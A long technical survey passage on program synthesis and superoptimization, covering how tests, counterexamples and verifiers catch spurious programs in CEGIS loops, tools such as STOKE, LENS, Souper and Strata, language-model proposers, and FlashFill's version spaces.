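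The largest example is the encryption standard AES. The reference program follows the published standard, and the sketch replaces most of the work in one round of the cipher with lookups in tables that hold 1,024 unknown 32-bit constants in total. There are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ ways to fill them in. Sketch found a correct one after 655 iterations (the paper's introduction gives 600). Proposing candidates took 13 minutes and verifying them took 66. Each test supplies one 128-bit output, so determining the tables' 32,768 bits takes at least about 256 tests, and the loop used less than three times that many.

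Sketch's verifier performs a bounded check. For bit manipulation on fixed-size words, the check can cover every input, so the result is fully verified. For most of the benchmarks on ordinary integers, it covered only inputs from 0 to 8. Solar-Lezama reports that the resulting programs were also correct beyond that range, but he had to examine them by hand to establish this. In the capping example, a check from 0 to 8 would accept "if x > 8 then 0 else x".

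### Six grammars and five tools

Solar-Lezama's trend line compares different problems, so it cannot show what happens when the program space for one problem grows. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, using 180 problems in which the synthesizer has to find a *loop invariant*, a condition on a program's variables that holds before a loop starts and remains true after every pass through it. The invariant must also be strong enough to prove the desired result when the loop ends. A logic solver can check these requirements and return a counterexample if any of them fails.

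The experiment used five synthesizers: CVC4, EUSolver, LoopInvGen, SketchAC (an extension of Sketch) and Stoch. Each ran on every problem with six grammars, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. Each grammar contains the one before it, and the table shows what each one adds. The last two columns give LoopInvGen's results on one problem, fib_19.

| Grammar | What it adds | Time on fib_19 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
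| Equalities | = | no solution | – |
| Intervals | <, ≤, > and ≥ | 0.32 s | 19 |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 2.49 s | 57 |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 68.0 s | 88 |

Richer grammars helped at first, because some invariants cannot be written in the poorer ones. But every tool also began to fail on problems it had solved with a smaller grammar, and these failures became more common as the grammar grew. With the Polyhedra grammar, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems, of which it had solved 18 with Intervals, 10 with Octagons and 4 with Equalities (some with more than one of these). LoopInvGen failed on 10 such problems once the grammar allowed multiplication of variables. In these failures, the tool found no invariant in time; it did not return a wrong one.

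A larger grammar can slow the search in two ways. The synthesizer has more expressions to get through before the right one, and more of them may be spurious, which adds rounds. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues recorded the number of rounds in LoopInvGen and compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. The larger grammar was slower in 65% of the pairs. Of these slower pairs, the number of rounds was unchanged in 67%, higher in 27% and lower in 6%.

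So in about two thirds of the slowdowns there is no sign of extra spurious candidates, and the larger space alone seems to explain the delay. When the larger grammar did need more rounds, it was slower in 79% of cases. The comparison leaves out failed runs, because the number of rounds they would have needed is unknown, so it may understate the effect of spurious candidates on the hardest problems.

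The problem fib_19 is a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = m, where m is between 0 and n. While x is less than n, the loop adds 1 to x, and it also adds 1 to y whenever the new x is greater than m. The task is to prove that y = n at the end. In effect, y is always the larger of x and m. LoopInvGen expresses this as

n ≥ y and y ≥ x and (m = y or (x ≥ m and x ≥ y)).

The loop ends when x ≥ n. Together with n ≥ y and y ≥ x, this forces y to equal n.

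LoopInvGen found exactly this invariant in 57 rounds with Polyhedra and 88 with Peano. It builds an invariant from smaller conditions, and its attempts with Peano included ones such as 2y = n and y(m − 1) = m, which helped to fit the examples so far but have little to do with how the loop works.

Even here, extra rounds account for only a small part of the extra time. From Intervals to Peano, the number of rounds grew 4.6-fold and the time grew more than 200-fold, so the average round took about 46 times as long. This was partly because each round had more expressions to search, and perhaps also because it had more examples to fit.

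### Counting spurious programs

For a synthesis problem S and a set of examples Z, Padhi and colleagues define the *potential for overfitting*, Ω(S, Z), as the number of spurious programs in the grammar when Z is the test set.

Their simplest theorem, Theorem 5, is that if one grammar contains another, Ω is at least as large for the bigger grammar, given the same specification and examples. The proof is that every spurious program in the smaller grammar is also in the bigger one, where it still fits the examples and violates the specification. The theorem does not prove that the search is more likely to choose a spurious program, since that also depends on the order in which the search tries candidates.

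Theorem 3 gives a size at which spurious programs become unavoidable for some problem. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs and |Y| the number of possible outputs, both finite. The number of different sets of m examples, with m smaller than |X|, is

|X|! · |Y|ᵐ / (m! · (|X| − m)!).

If the grammar can express more functions than there are possible sets of m examples, then for some solvable problem, every set of m correct examples leaves at least one spurious program. A set of examples singles out a function if no other function in the grammar fits it. Each set singles out at most one function, so at least one function is not singled out by any set of m examples. A specification that requires that function gives the problem.

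For functions from three bits to one bit, there are 28 ways to choose two inputs and four ways to assign their outputs, which makes 112 possible pairs of examples. Each pair can single out at most one function, so any grammar with at least 113 of these functions includes one that no two examples can single out. Much smaller grammars can require more examples, since the nine single-exception functions in the previous section include one that no seven examples can single out.

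Theorem 1 applies the same kind of counting to the CEGIS loop. If the search is deterministic, the counterexamples it has received determine its next candidate. The number of possible sequences of at most m counterexamples is

Σ |X|! · |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!, with i running from 0 to m.

If the grammar can express more functions than there are sequences of at most m counterexamples, the search can't propose all of them within m counterexamples, even if the verifier always picks the most helpful ones. For Boolean functions of three bits and m = 2, there are 1 + 16 + 224 = 241 sequences, so any search misses at least 15 of the 256 functions. Padhi and colleagues call the result a "no free lunch" theorem because a different search could find any one of the missed functions immediately by proposing it first.

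Theorems 2 and 4 extend Theorems 1 and 3 to infinite sets of inputs, such as all the integers, but only for grammars that express uncountably many functions, which is too many for even an infinite numbered list. The programs in an ordinary programming language can be listed in order of length, because each is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so these two theorems don't apply to ordinary languages. Romanik and Vitter's branching programs are more relevant, since they show that there may be no finite test set that is enough even for a very simple ordinary language.

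### Searching several grammars

Since smaller grammars contain fewer spurious programs, Padhi and colleagues tried searching them alongside the large one. Their first method, PLearn, runs several copies of a synthesizer in parallel, each with a different grammar, and returns the first solution. Any solution in a smaller grammar is also valid in the larger one. For a problem with the Polyhedra grammar, PLearn runs four copies, one each for Equalities, Intervals, Octagons and Polyhedra.

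Without PLearn, each tool's failures first fell and then rose as the grammar grew. With PLearn, the tools failed less often for a given grammar, and failures tended to decrease as the grammar grew. The comparison somewhat favors PLearn, because six copies running for 30 minutes use up to six times as much processor time as one.

Their second method, hybrid enumeration, avoids this overhead by searching all the grammars in a single process. It orders expressions roughly by cᵏ, where c is the number of building blocks in the grammar and k is the size of the expression. For example, it would try expressions of size 4 from a grammar with five building blocks (5⁴ = 625) before those of size 3 from a grammar with ten (10³ = 1,000). It also reuses expressions it has already built, so it never tries the same one twice.

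After Padhi and colleagues added hybrid enumeration to LoopInvGen, failures decreased as the grammar grew. The median running time stayed within 4% of the original tool's, whereas PLearn's median total processor time with the Peano grammar was 5.5 times as high. On the invariant problems from a 2018 synthesis competition, the new version solved 117 in 429 seconds, compared with 115 in 2,191 seconds for a version that had won the competition. The gain therefore does not depend on extra processors, and a synthesizer can have access to a large program space without searching all of it from the start.

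### Which counterexamples help

The choice of counterexample can greatly affect the number of rounds. In the capping example, the search would go through 100 candidates if the verifier always returned the smallest counterexample, because each new test would raise the threshold by only one. If the verifier always returned the largest, the third candidate would be correct.

In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia study whether the search ever settles on a correct program when the space is infinite. In their model, programs accept or reject whole numbers. The search receives a stream of numbers that the correct program accepts, and a counterexample is a number that the candidate wrongly accepts. They prove that a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample makes no more problems solvable than one that may return any counterexample. Given a counterexample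 c, the search can find the smallest one itself. For each number up to c that the candidate accepts, it proposes a program that accepts only that number. This may take many extra queries, but they do not analyze speed.

They also prove that synthesis can solve fewer problems when the verifier returns only counterexamples below a fixed limit. Suppose the correct program accepts either every number or only the numbers from 0 to some unknown k. Any finite list of accepted numbers is consistent with both possibilities. When the search proposes "accept everything", an unrestricted verifier returns a number above k if the correct program stops at k, and otherwise accepts the proposal. A verifier that checks only numbers below 1,000 finds no error in "accept everything" if k is 5,000. More rounds do not help, because every number that would expose the error is outside the range it checks.

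Jha and Seshia also apply the teaching-dimension bound from the previous section to CEGIS. Their proof assumes that the counterexamples single out the correct program, but a loop with a sound verifier can stop earlier, because a proof that a candidate is correct can replace many tests. For example, the nine single-exception functions have a teaching dimension of eight, but a search that starts by proposing "always 1" needs at most one counterexample, because the verifier either accepts the candidate or returns the one input on which the correct function outputs 0.

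When proofs are slow, a synthesizer can look for *distinguishing inputs* instead. It finds two programs that pass all the current tests but differ on some input, then gets the correct output for that input from a user or a reference program. At the end of the capping example, it might compare the thresholds 99 and 150 and request the output at x = 120. The correct output, 100, eliminates the threshold 150. The process ends when all the remaining programs behave identically. They are correct if the space contains a correct program, and a single final proof can check whether they are.

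### Language models as proposers

Recent systems replace the search with a language model, and their verifiers vary widely. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) notes that feedback to language models usually comes from compiling the code and running unit tests, which cover security properties poorly. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes a loop that returns a counterexample whenever a program violates a required property, but the loop checks the property only on training tasks.

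In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a language model writes programs that predict how a system moves from one state to the next. The loop has the same structure as CEGIS, but it looks for counterexamples by sampling transitions at random, so finding none does not prove the program correct. If a program omits a rule that matters in one transition out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the error. If the sample misses it, the loop stops and returns a spurious program, so allowing more rounds makes no difference.

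*Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) combines a search for counterexamples with a separate attempt at proof. The system synthesizes recursive functions from logical specifications, using a language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) to decide which programs to try first. A single counterexample can rule out many unfinished programs. For instance, if a function must insert an item into a list, any program that begins by returning an empty list for an empty input list is wrong, however it continues.

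With a Qwen2.5 model of 32 billion parameters, the system solved 30 of 32 benchmarks. The model alone solved none, and the best version without a language model solved 22. The system first searches for counterexamples and, if it finds none, tries to prove the program correct automatically. The automatic proof succeeded for 17 of the 30 solutions. The loop had accepted the other 13 only because it found no counterexample, and people then proved all 13 correct by hand. A failed search for counterexamples was therefore a reliable sign of correctness on these benchmarks, although 13 cases are too few to rule out a substantial error rate.

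Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked language models to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings, from examples of matching and non-matching strings. Their exact verifier could always confirm a correct answer or return a counterexample to a wrong one, because an algorithm can decide whether two regular expressions match exactly the same strings.

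On the hardest group of simple expressions, a model given random examples found the target in 3.2% of runs. Counterexamples raised the success rate to 23.8%, and the full method, in which the model also reflects on its errors and repairs its answers, raised it to 38.1%. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, reached 85.7% with the full method. On the hardest group in a richer language of expressions, the full method raised the success rate from 38.9% to 74.1%.

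Liu and colleagues also observed overfitting directly. Without an instruction to prefer simple answers, the models tended to propose long, overly specific expressions when they had seen only a few examples. This became less common as counterexamples accumulated, and removing the instruction had little effect on final success. The growing test set prevented much of the overfitting that a preference for simplicity would otherwise have had to prevent.

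Liu and colleagues also tested a broader search, in which the model proposed ten expressions in each round and the system kept the one that best fitted the examples so far. At three levels of difficulty, this solved 17, 13 and 13 out of 21 problems, compared with 18, 15 and 13 for a single proposal. They conclude that proposing more candidates is not enough by itself to improve the results. The differences are at most two problems per level, so they are little evidence that the extra candidates did harm. The extra candidates could not have caused a false acceptance, because the verifier compared each round's choice with the target on every possible string.

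## What verifiers reject in superoptimizers

Some superoptimizers test a candidate program first and then try to prove it correct, as in a CEGIS loop. Each counterexample found at the proof stage shows that a program passed the tests but is incorrect. The fraction of test-passing candidates rejected this way would show how much the proof adds. Few superoptimizer papers report both numbers needed to calculate it. Most describe the failures observed or say there were few.

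### Tests picked by hand

Massalin's superoptimizer tries programs for the Motorola 68020 processor in order of length and stops at the first one that matches a reference program. The first version compared programs exactly, by writing each output as a logical formula in the input bits and checking that the two programs' formulas had the same terms. Formulas for addition and multiplication can have around 2³¹ terms. The comparison was so slow that the search reached only programs of three instructions.

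The later version runs each candidate on inputs that Massalin chose for the target function. It tests 900 million programs in five hours, while the exact comparison would have taken about 260 days. It found programs of 12 instructions in several hours.

One of the functions is signum, which returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. The first three test inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. These rule out any program that always returns the same answer, always returns the same sign, or returns its input. The next inputs were every integer from −1024 to 1024. The search found a program of four instructions, while a C compiler had produced one of nine. The shorter program uses the carry, a bit that records an overflow from an addition or a borrow in a subtraction.

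| Instruction | x > 0 | x = 0 | x < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double x | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Subtract d and the carry from d | d = 0 | d = 0 | d = −1 |
| Subtract the doubled x and the carry from 0 | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Add d and the carry to d | d = 1 | d = 0 | d = −1 |

A person can check a program this short by hand, but the input −2³¹ needs separate attention. Doubling it gives 0 in 32 bits, so the third instruction subtracts only the carry. That still causes a borrow, and the program correctly returns −1.

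Massalin found that programs very rarely passed the tests and then failed the exact comparison, so the later version omits that comparison. Massalin instead inspected its output by hand and had "yet to find an incorrect program". This is encouraging, but each run stops at its first match, so the evidence covers only one program per successful run, not the hundreds of millions of candidates. Even a hundred correct programs in a row would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

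The signum tests would also pass a program that is wrong for many larger integers. The 68020 has 16-bit forms of its arithmetic instructions, which use only the lower half of a register. If the first and third instructions in the table take this form, the program returns the sign of the lower 16 bits of x. This matches the sign of x for every integer from −1024 to 1024, so the altered program passes all the tests, but it returns −1 for 40,000 and 0 for 65,536. It has as many instructions as the correct program, so a search that included the 16-bit forms and tried them first would have returned it.

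A single random 32-bit input would expose the error in this program half the time. But random inputs would almost never include 0, where a wrong signum program is also likely to fail. Each kind of test catches errors that the other misses.

Massalin also tried the tests on programs that use pointers (numbers that serve as memory addresses) and called the results inconclusive. The exact comparison didn't help with these programs because its formulas must account for all possible memory contents, and even 256 bytes of memory have 2²⁰⁴⁸ of them.

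### What random tests miss

Bansal and Aiken, unlike Massalin, found programs that passed the tests but failed the proof, though they do not say how many. Almost all the failures they describe involve computations that lose information. A sequence of instructions may work with many bits and then reduce them to one, and the tests check only that one.

Their main example is a comparison for equality. Of their 18 test states, one sets every bit to 0, one sets every bit to 1, and the other 16 are random. Suppose code returns 1 if x + 1 equals y and 0 otherwise, where x and y are 32-bit numbers. The all-zeros state compares 1 with 0, and the all-ones state, where x and y are both −1, compares 0 with −1. Both comparisons are false, and a random state makes the comparison true about once in four billion draws. Code that always returns 0 therefore passes all 18 tests almost every time. Even with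 the two random states that the system uses for its initial hash, the chance of exposing the error is about one in 240 million.

Memory causes a similar problem. Suppose a sequence stores a number at address p and then reads the number at address q. Swapping the two operations gives the same result unless p and q are equal, and the tests almost never make them equal. This may also explain why Massalin's tests on pointers were inconclusive. Bansal and Aiken's solver covers this case with a formula stating that two reads from equal addresses return equal data, and it treats any two addresses as possibly equal unless it has information to the contrary.

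Several differences between the two systems could account for their different experiences:

- Massalin searched 10 to 15 hand-picked operations at a time, nearly all on registers. Bansal and Aiken's system handles about 300, including reads and writes to memory.
- Massalin chose tests for each function, while Bansal and Aiken used the same 18 states for every pair of sequences.
- Massalin compared candidates with one reference program at a time, while Bansal and Aiken's system looks each one up in a table of all the sequences they wanted to improve. The same tests therefore have to separate far more pairs of programs.

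The first and third differences both broaden the search, which should produce more spurious matches. But the tests also changed, so the contrast is not clear evidence that the broader search was the cause.

Accepting an incorrect program would have done more damage in Bansal and Aiken's superoptimizer than in Massalin's earlier one. Massalin's produced single programs for an assembly programmer to look over. Bansal and Aiken's stores its results as replacement rules, about 3,000 for code size and 2,100 for speed, and applies them automatically to other programs. On a standard set of benchmarks, a handful of rules accounted for about two thirds of some 28,600 replacements, so if one of those rules had been wrong, it could have put the same error in thousands of places.

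### Tests that steer the search

STOKE, the superoptimizer of Schkufza and colleagues, uses tests to guide its search as well as to reject candidates. It keeps a current program of up to 50 instructions and repeatedly proposes a random change, such as a different operation, a different operand or a swap of two instructions. A cost function determines whether the change stays. One part of the cost estimates running time, and the other measures how far the program's outputs are from the correct ones.

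For the second part, STOKE runs the program on its tests, 32 by default, and counts the wrong output bits. It adds penalties for invalid memory accesses, floating-point exceptions and reads of undefined data. The penalty for a correct value in the wrong register is small, so the search can keep a useful partial result and move it later. With this rule, the search found a program for one cryptographic routine that had no wrong bits or penalties on the tests. Without the rule, it did little better than random guessing in the same amount of time.

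To decide on a change, STOKE draws a random number p between 0 and 1 and accepts the new program if

new cost < old cost − ln(p)/β,

where β is 0.1. Since ln(p) is negative, STOKE always accepts a program that costs less. It accepts an increase of 10 about 37% of the time, and an increase of 100 about once in 22,000 times. Because it draws p first, it knows the highest acceptable cost before it runs any tests and can stop as soon as the running total exceeds it. Most bad proposals therefore need only a few of the 32 tests.

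STOKE calls the verifier only when a program gets every output bit right on every test. The correctness cost is 0 if the proof succeeds and 1 if it fails, and after a failure STOKE adds the counterexample to the test set. Running the verifier on every proposal would be far too slow. It would also give the search no direction, because the result would be the same whether a program got one bit wrong or all of them.

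The search has two phases. The first starts from random instructions and looks only for a correct program. The second starts from a program known to be correct and looks for a faster one. Schkufza and colleagues deliberately let the second phase pass through incorrect programs on the way to a faster correct one, which makes the verifier important.

One of their benchmarks, taken from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of techniques for manipulating bits, rounds a number x up to the next power of two. The book's code subtracts 1, fills every position below the highest 1 with 1s, and then adds 1. The filling takes five steps, each combining the number with a copy of itself shifted right, first by 1 place, then by 2, 4, 8 and 16.

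Suppose a search deletes the last of these steps. Each 1 now spreads over only the next 15 positions, so the code fails if x − 1 contains a 1 followed by at least sixteen 0s. It fails on exactly one 32-bit input in 8,192. The shortened code would pass 32 random tests 99.6% of the time, and it is faster than the correct code. A verifier could reject it with the counterexample 65,537, for which the shortened code returns 131,071 instead of 131,072. These two numbers differ in 18 bits, so once 65,537 is in the test set, the error adds 18 to the cost, much more than omitting a shift and an OR subtracts.

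Schkufza and colleagues write that only a few proofs need to fail before the test set reliably predicts which programs are correct, but they do not give a number. Their explanation fits the example, since one well-placed counterexample also rules out many other programs that fail to fill a long gap.

A correct program can still fail verification. To keep proofs fast, STOKE's verifier treats 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown functions, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It therefore cannot prove that a multiplication by 2 is equivalent to the shift that correctly replaces it. Because this simplification can make STOKE reject correct programs, though never accept wrong ones, a count of failed proofs would somewhat overstate the number of spurious programs.

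### Where STOKE got stuck

The first phase of STOKE's search failed on three of the 25 *Hacker's Delight* benchmarks, including rounding up to a power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns 0 gets at most one bit wrong per test. The book's code also returns 0 for inputs above 2³¹, because the next power of two does not fit in 32 bits, so the constant 0 is correct on about half of uniformly random inputs. Over 32 such tests, it gets about 16 of 1,024 bits wrong.

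A nearly finished program can score much worse than one that always returns 0. Suppose a program lacks only the final step, adding 1. If the correct answer is 2³¹, it returns 2³¹ − 1, in which all 32 bits are wrong. Over 32 random tests, its output register has about 1,008 wrong bits. The search can easily settle on the constant 0, and the cost function does little to guide it towards the correct program.

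One of the other two benchmarks finds the next larger number with the same number of 1 bits, and the other swaps two groups of bits within a number. According to Schkufza and colleagues, each also has a simple wrong alternative that differs from the right answer by a single bit. They expect the same difficulty with any complex computation that ends in a single yes-or-no value, because a partly correct program can't produce a partly correct output.

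None of this led STOKE to accept an incorrect program. The constant 0 fails about half of the tests, so STOKE never sends it to the verifier. On these benchmarks, the tests did not guide the first phase to a correct program before time ran out. The second phase started from the compiler's original code and produced programs about as fast as those from production compilers.

### A wrong program in print

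One rewrite that Schkufza and colleagues published does not match its specification. The benchmark, SAXPY, multiplies each element of an array x by a number a and adds the corresponding element of an array y. Their version handles four 32-bit integers at a time, which STOKE's rewrite loads into one 128-bit register and processes together. The production compilers missed this improvement.

The printed code multiplies with the instruction pmullw and adds with paddw. Both treat the register as eight separate 16-bit numbers, so nothing carries from the lower half of a 32-bit integer to the upper half. When a = 1, x = 70,000 and y = 0, the code returns 4,464 instead of 70,000. Since 70,000 is 65,536 + 4,464, the upper and lower halves of x are 1 and 4,464. Those of a are 0 and 1, so multiplying half by half gives 0 and 4,464.

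The most likely explanation is a misprint. The instructions for 32-bit numbers, pmulld and paddd, each differ by one letter from those printed. The preprint and the published paper print the same instructions, but an error in the preprint could easily have carried over.

Random tests would also have caught the error immediately, because with random 32-bit values the upper half of each result would be right only about once in 65,536 times. The code could have passed if the tests used only small numbers, since it is correct when a, the array elements and the results are all non-negative and below 65,536. Such tests are possible because STOKE takes the contents of memory from a program the user supplies. But a sound verifier should still have rejected the code. If STOKE returned the code printed in the paper, both the tests and the verifier missed the error, but the listing alone is not enough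 to show that this happened.

### Starting with one test

STOKE begins with 32 tests so that few incorrect programs reach its verifier. LENS, the search algorithm in *Scaling up Superoptimization* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016), begins with one test and adds another only when an incorrect program passes all the existing tests and the solver returns a counterexample.

Adding tests can slow down an enumerative search, which explores only one program from each group that gives the same outputs on the current tests. Every new test splits some groups, so the search has more programs to explore. Earlier systems also restarted the search after each counterexample and went through many of the same programs again. LENS keeps its previous work and applies the new test only to programs that passed all the earlier ones.

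LENS also searches mostly on a simplified machine with 4-bit numbers. These have so few possible values that LENS can tabulate the inverse of every instruction and search backwards from the desired output as well as forwards from the input. But wrong programs also pass tests more easily. A program that returns a single arbitrary 4-bit value passes a test with probability 1/16, compared with about one in four billion for a 32-bit value.

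The solver therefore makes two checks. It first compares the candidate with the reference program on the 4-bit machine, and LENS adds any counterexample to the test set. If the candidate passes, LENS restores the full-size constants and the solver compares the programs again at full width. This second check is essential because a candidate can be correct at 4 bits but wrong at full width. For example, x AND 15 equals x for every 4-bit number, but not for any 32-bit number outside the range 0 to 15. A candidate that fails only the second check adds no test, because no 4-bit input would expose it.

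With all its improvements, LENS solved 20 benchmarks, while a version that worked like the earlier systems solved 11. On the benchmarks both solved, LENS was 11 times as fast on average. This fell to about five times when the older version could refine its tests without restarting but had none of the other improvements. Handling spurious programs more efficiently therefore seems to have roughly doubled the speed, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of problems. Phothilimthana and colleagues don't report the number of failed proofs, which would be hard to compare with STOKE's anyway, since a system that starts with one small test will have more rejections than one that starts with 32 large ones.

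### A solver without a test stage

Souper is a superoptimizer for LLVM, a widely used system for building compilers. It takes a fragment of a program in LLVM's intermediate language, generates possible replacements, and uses a solver to check whether each one is equivalent to the original. In *PrediPrune*, Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated up to 300 candidates for each of 6,534 different fragments and checked all 641,758 candidates with a solver. Only 53,377, or 8.3%, were correct.

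The solver rejected 588,381 candidates, or 91.7%, which is the largest rejection rate in this literature with a clear count behind it. Ishimwe and colleagues describe no test stage before the solver, so one or two inputs might have exposed most of these candidates as wrong. The rate therefore describes the programs the search proposes, not how many wrong programs pass tests. A post-test rejection rate would have to include only candidates that had passed tests.

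A broad search can take a long time when each candidate needs a proof. Ishimwe and colleagues ran Souper on samples of up to 2,000 fragments from each program in a standard benchmark suite. The run took 654 hours and produced 1,042 successful optimizations and 6,897 timeouts. A timeout leaves the original code in place, so it can't introduce an error, though Souper may miss an improvement.

PrediPrune addresses this with a small neural network that predicts whether a candidate is correct from features such as how many operations it shares with the original code. The network discards a candidate only if it estimates the chance of correctness to be below 1 in 10,000. At this threshold it keeps 99% of the correct candidates, but about nine in ten of those it passes to the solver are still wrong. Combined with an earlier method that analyzes the flow of data through the code, it cut the time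 from 654 to 320 hours. The earlier method alone cut it to 363 hours.

When a solver checks the programs that pass a test filter, it matters little that some are wrong, though Ishimwe and colleagues criticize test filtering for this reason. Valid tests also have an advantage over the neural network's predictions because they never discard a program equivalent to the original, while the network sometimes does. The combined method found 963 optimizations, compared with 1,087 for the earlier method alone.

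### Comparing the survivors with each other

A solver can compare a candidate with a reference program only if someone has written down what each machine instruction does. Heule, Schkufza and colleagues (2016) built Strata to learn those descriptions for the x86-64 processors found in most desktop computers and servers. Strata's reference is the processor itself. It can run an instruction on the processor and observe the output, but it has no formula to give to a solver.

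Strata starts with a set of instructions whose formulas are known. For an unknown instruction, it searches for a short program of known instructions that gives the same outputs on the tests. It then combines their formulas into a formula for the new instruction, which it adds to the known set and can use to describe more complex instructions. *Stratified synthesis* (2016) reports obtaining formulas for 1,795 instruction variants this way. An early mistake could make later formulas wrong, because they may build on it.

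To catch mistakes, Strata uses the distinguishing-input method from the previous section, with the processor supplying the correct outputs. It searches for several programs that pass the same tests and uses a solver to check whether they are equivalent.

Heule and colleagues counted the results of 7,075 such decisions:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solver proved the programs equivalent | 6,669 | 94.26% |
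| Program started a new equivalence class | 356 | 5.03% |
| Solver found a counterexample | 50 | 0.71% |

The middle row probably contains cases in which the solver could neither prove equivalence nor find a valid counterexample. If so, between 0.71% and 5.74% of decisions involved a real disagreement, depending on how many of the undecided programs differed.

Even the lower figure is far higher than we would expect if wrong programs returned arbitrary outputs, since almost none of those would pass even a few tests. The survivors that disagree must be nearly right, like the rounding code without its last step. Good tests are not the only possible explanation for the high rate of agreement. Many of the programs that a search finds are different ways of writing the same function, so a second survivor may repeat the first one's mistake. The 0.71% therefore measures only detected disagreement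 between survivors, and the share of survivors that are wrong could be higher or lower.

To check for mistakes that the learned formulas might share, *Stratified synthesis* compares them with handwritten formulas where those exist. The two were formally equivalent for all but 50 instructions, and in all 50 the handwritten formula was wrong. (These are unrelated to the 50 counterexamples in the table.) The comparison therefore found no errors in the formulas learned using tests and mutual checks.

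Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) used the learned formulas as the starting point for a more complete description of x86-64, and made several corrections or improvements for soundness and efficiency. They wrote the formulas for the remaining instructions by hand from Intel's manual. Strata had already exposed 50 errors in other formulas written this way.

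## How many programs fit a user's examples

Strata could run a processor to get the correct output for any input. Someone who wants to extract the surnames from a column of names knows the right answer for every row but has to type each one by hand, so the test set often contains only one or two examples.

Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied how people asked for string-processing programs on Excel help forums. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from lines of mixed text and posted a few examples. An expert's first two programs were spurious. The first took the 12 characters after a closing square bracket and failed on a row with no bracket. The second took three characters before the first hyphen and eight after it, and failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third looked for any text of the form ???-???-????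 and worked on the whole sheet.

Gulwani's system does the expert's job in a fraction of a second. Microsoft released it in Excel 2013 as FlashFill.

### Storing every program that fits

A FlashFill program builds its output by joining pieces of text. Each piece is either constant text or a copy of part of the input. The program can find where a copy starts and ends by counting characters or matching a pattern, such as the start of the second word.

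FlashFill computes a *version space*, the set of all programs in its language that fit the user's examples, leaving out only certain kinds of loop. Suppose, for example, that a program in a much smaller language can only copy one stretch of the input, and locates each end of the stretch by counting characters or words from the left or right. The user wants surnames and gives two examples.

| | Fits "Ada Lovelace" → "Lovelace" | Also fits "Alan Turing" → "Turing" |
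|---|---|---|
| Start of the copy | after 4 characters; 8 characters before the end; start of word 2; start of the last word | start of word 2; start of the last word |
| End of the copy | after 12 characters; end of the text; end of word 2; end of the last word | end of the text; end of word 2; end of the last word |
| Programs | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Any start in a column works with any end in the same column, so two lists of four entries represent 16 programs. The second example shortens both lists, and the fraction of programs left is the product of the fractions left in each list. If an example removed 90% of the entries from each list, it would remove 99% of the programs.

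FlashFill uses a similar method for programs that build the output by joining pieces. The word "Lovelace" contains 36 pieces of consecutive letters, and there are 128 ways to cut it into pieces. FlashFill stores the pieces as links in a graph whose nodes are the nine positions before, between and after the letters. Each link has a list of ways to produce its piece, and any path from the first node to the last, with one entry chosen for each link, is a program. If every list had two entries, 72 entries would represent 4,374 programs. When the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds another graph and keeps only the paths that the two have in common.

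*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wanted to put "Mr." before each name and gave the example "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". FlashFill found over a thousand ways to copy the "r" of "Mr." from the input and over ten thousand ways to copy "Roger", for a total of more than 10⁷ programs. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) reports that up to 10³⁰ programs can still fit the user's examples in a typical session.

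### A middle name

The six programs that fit both surname examples do not agree on "Grace Murray Hopper".

| | Copy to the end of the text | Copy to the end of word 2 | Copy to the end of the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from word 2 | Murray Hopper | Murray | Murray Hopper |
| Copy from the last word | Hopper | error | Hopper |

A third example, "Grace Murray Hopper" → "Hopper", leaves two programs that fit all three. Both are wrong on "Bill Gates, Sr.", a name in one of Gulwani's test tasks. One returns "Sr." and the other returns "Sr". No program in the small language handles both this name and the three examples. FlashFill's language has one because it allows conditions. The program takes the word before the comma if there is a comma, and the last word otherwise.

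Conditions also create new ways to fit the examples by accident. When no single program fits all the examples, FlashFill sorts them into groups and searches for a condition that separates the groups. One of Gulwani's colleagues had a list of web links with their numbers of visits and wanted to keep only the visits to a folder called "pictures". FlashFill's program tested whether a link contained six slashes, and it produced the right numbers because every picture link in the sheet did and no other link did. The link to a picture saved directly in the folder would have had only five slashes, so the program would have left it out.

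Gulwani argues that such a program is good enough because it only needs to be right on the rows in the spreadsheet. The specification is then finite, and the slash program satisfies it. The program becomes spurious if the user keeps it and runs it on next month's links.

### Ranking the programs that fit

When a version space contains both correct and spurious programs, the system has to choose one. Gulwani's original ranking used hand-written preferences for simplicity. It favored programs that had fewer pieces, used patterns instead of character counts, and copied text instead of using constant text.

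No fixed preference between constant text and text copied from the input works for every task. In the "Mr. Roger" example, the "r" of "Mr." should be constant. A program that copies it from the last letter of the name turns "Simon" into "Mn. Simon". Another user gave the example "Mark Sipser" → "M.Sipser". Here the "M" should be copied from the input, because a constant "M" would turn "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson".

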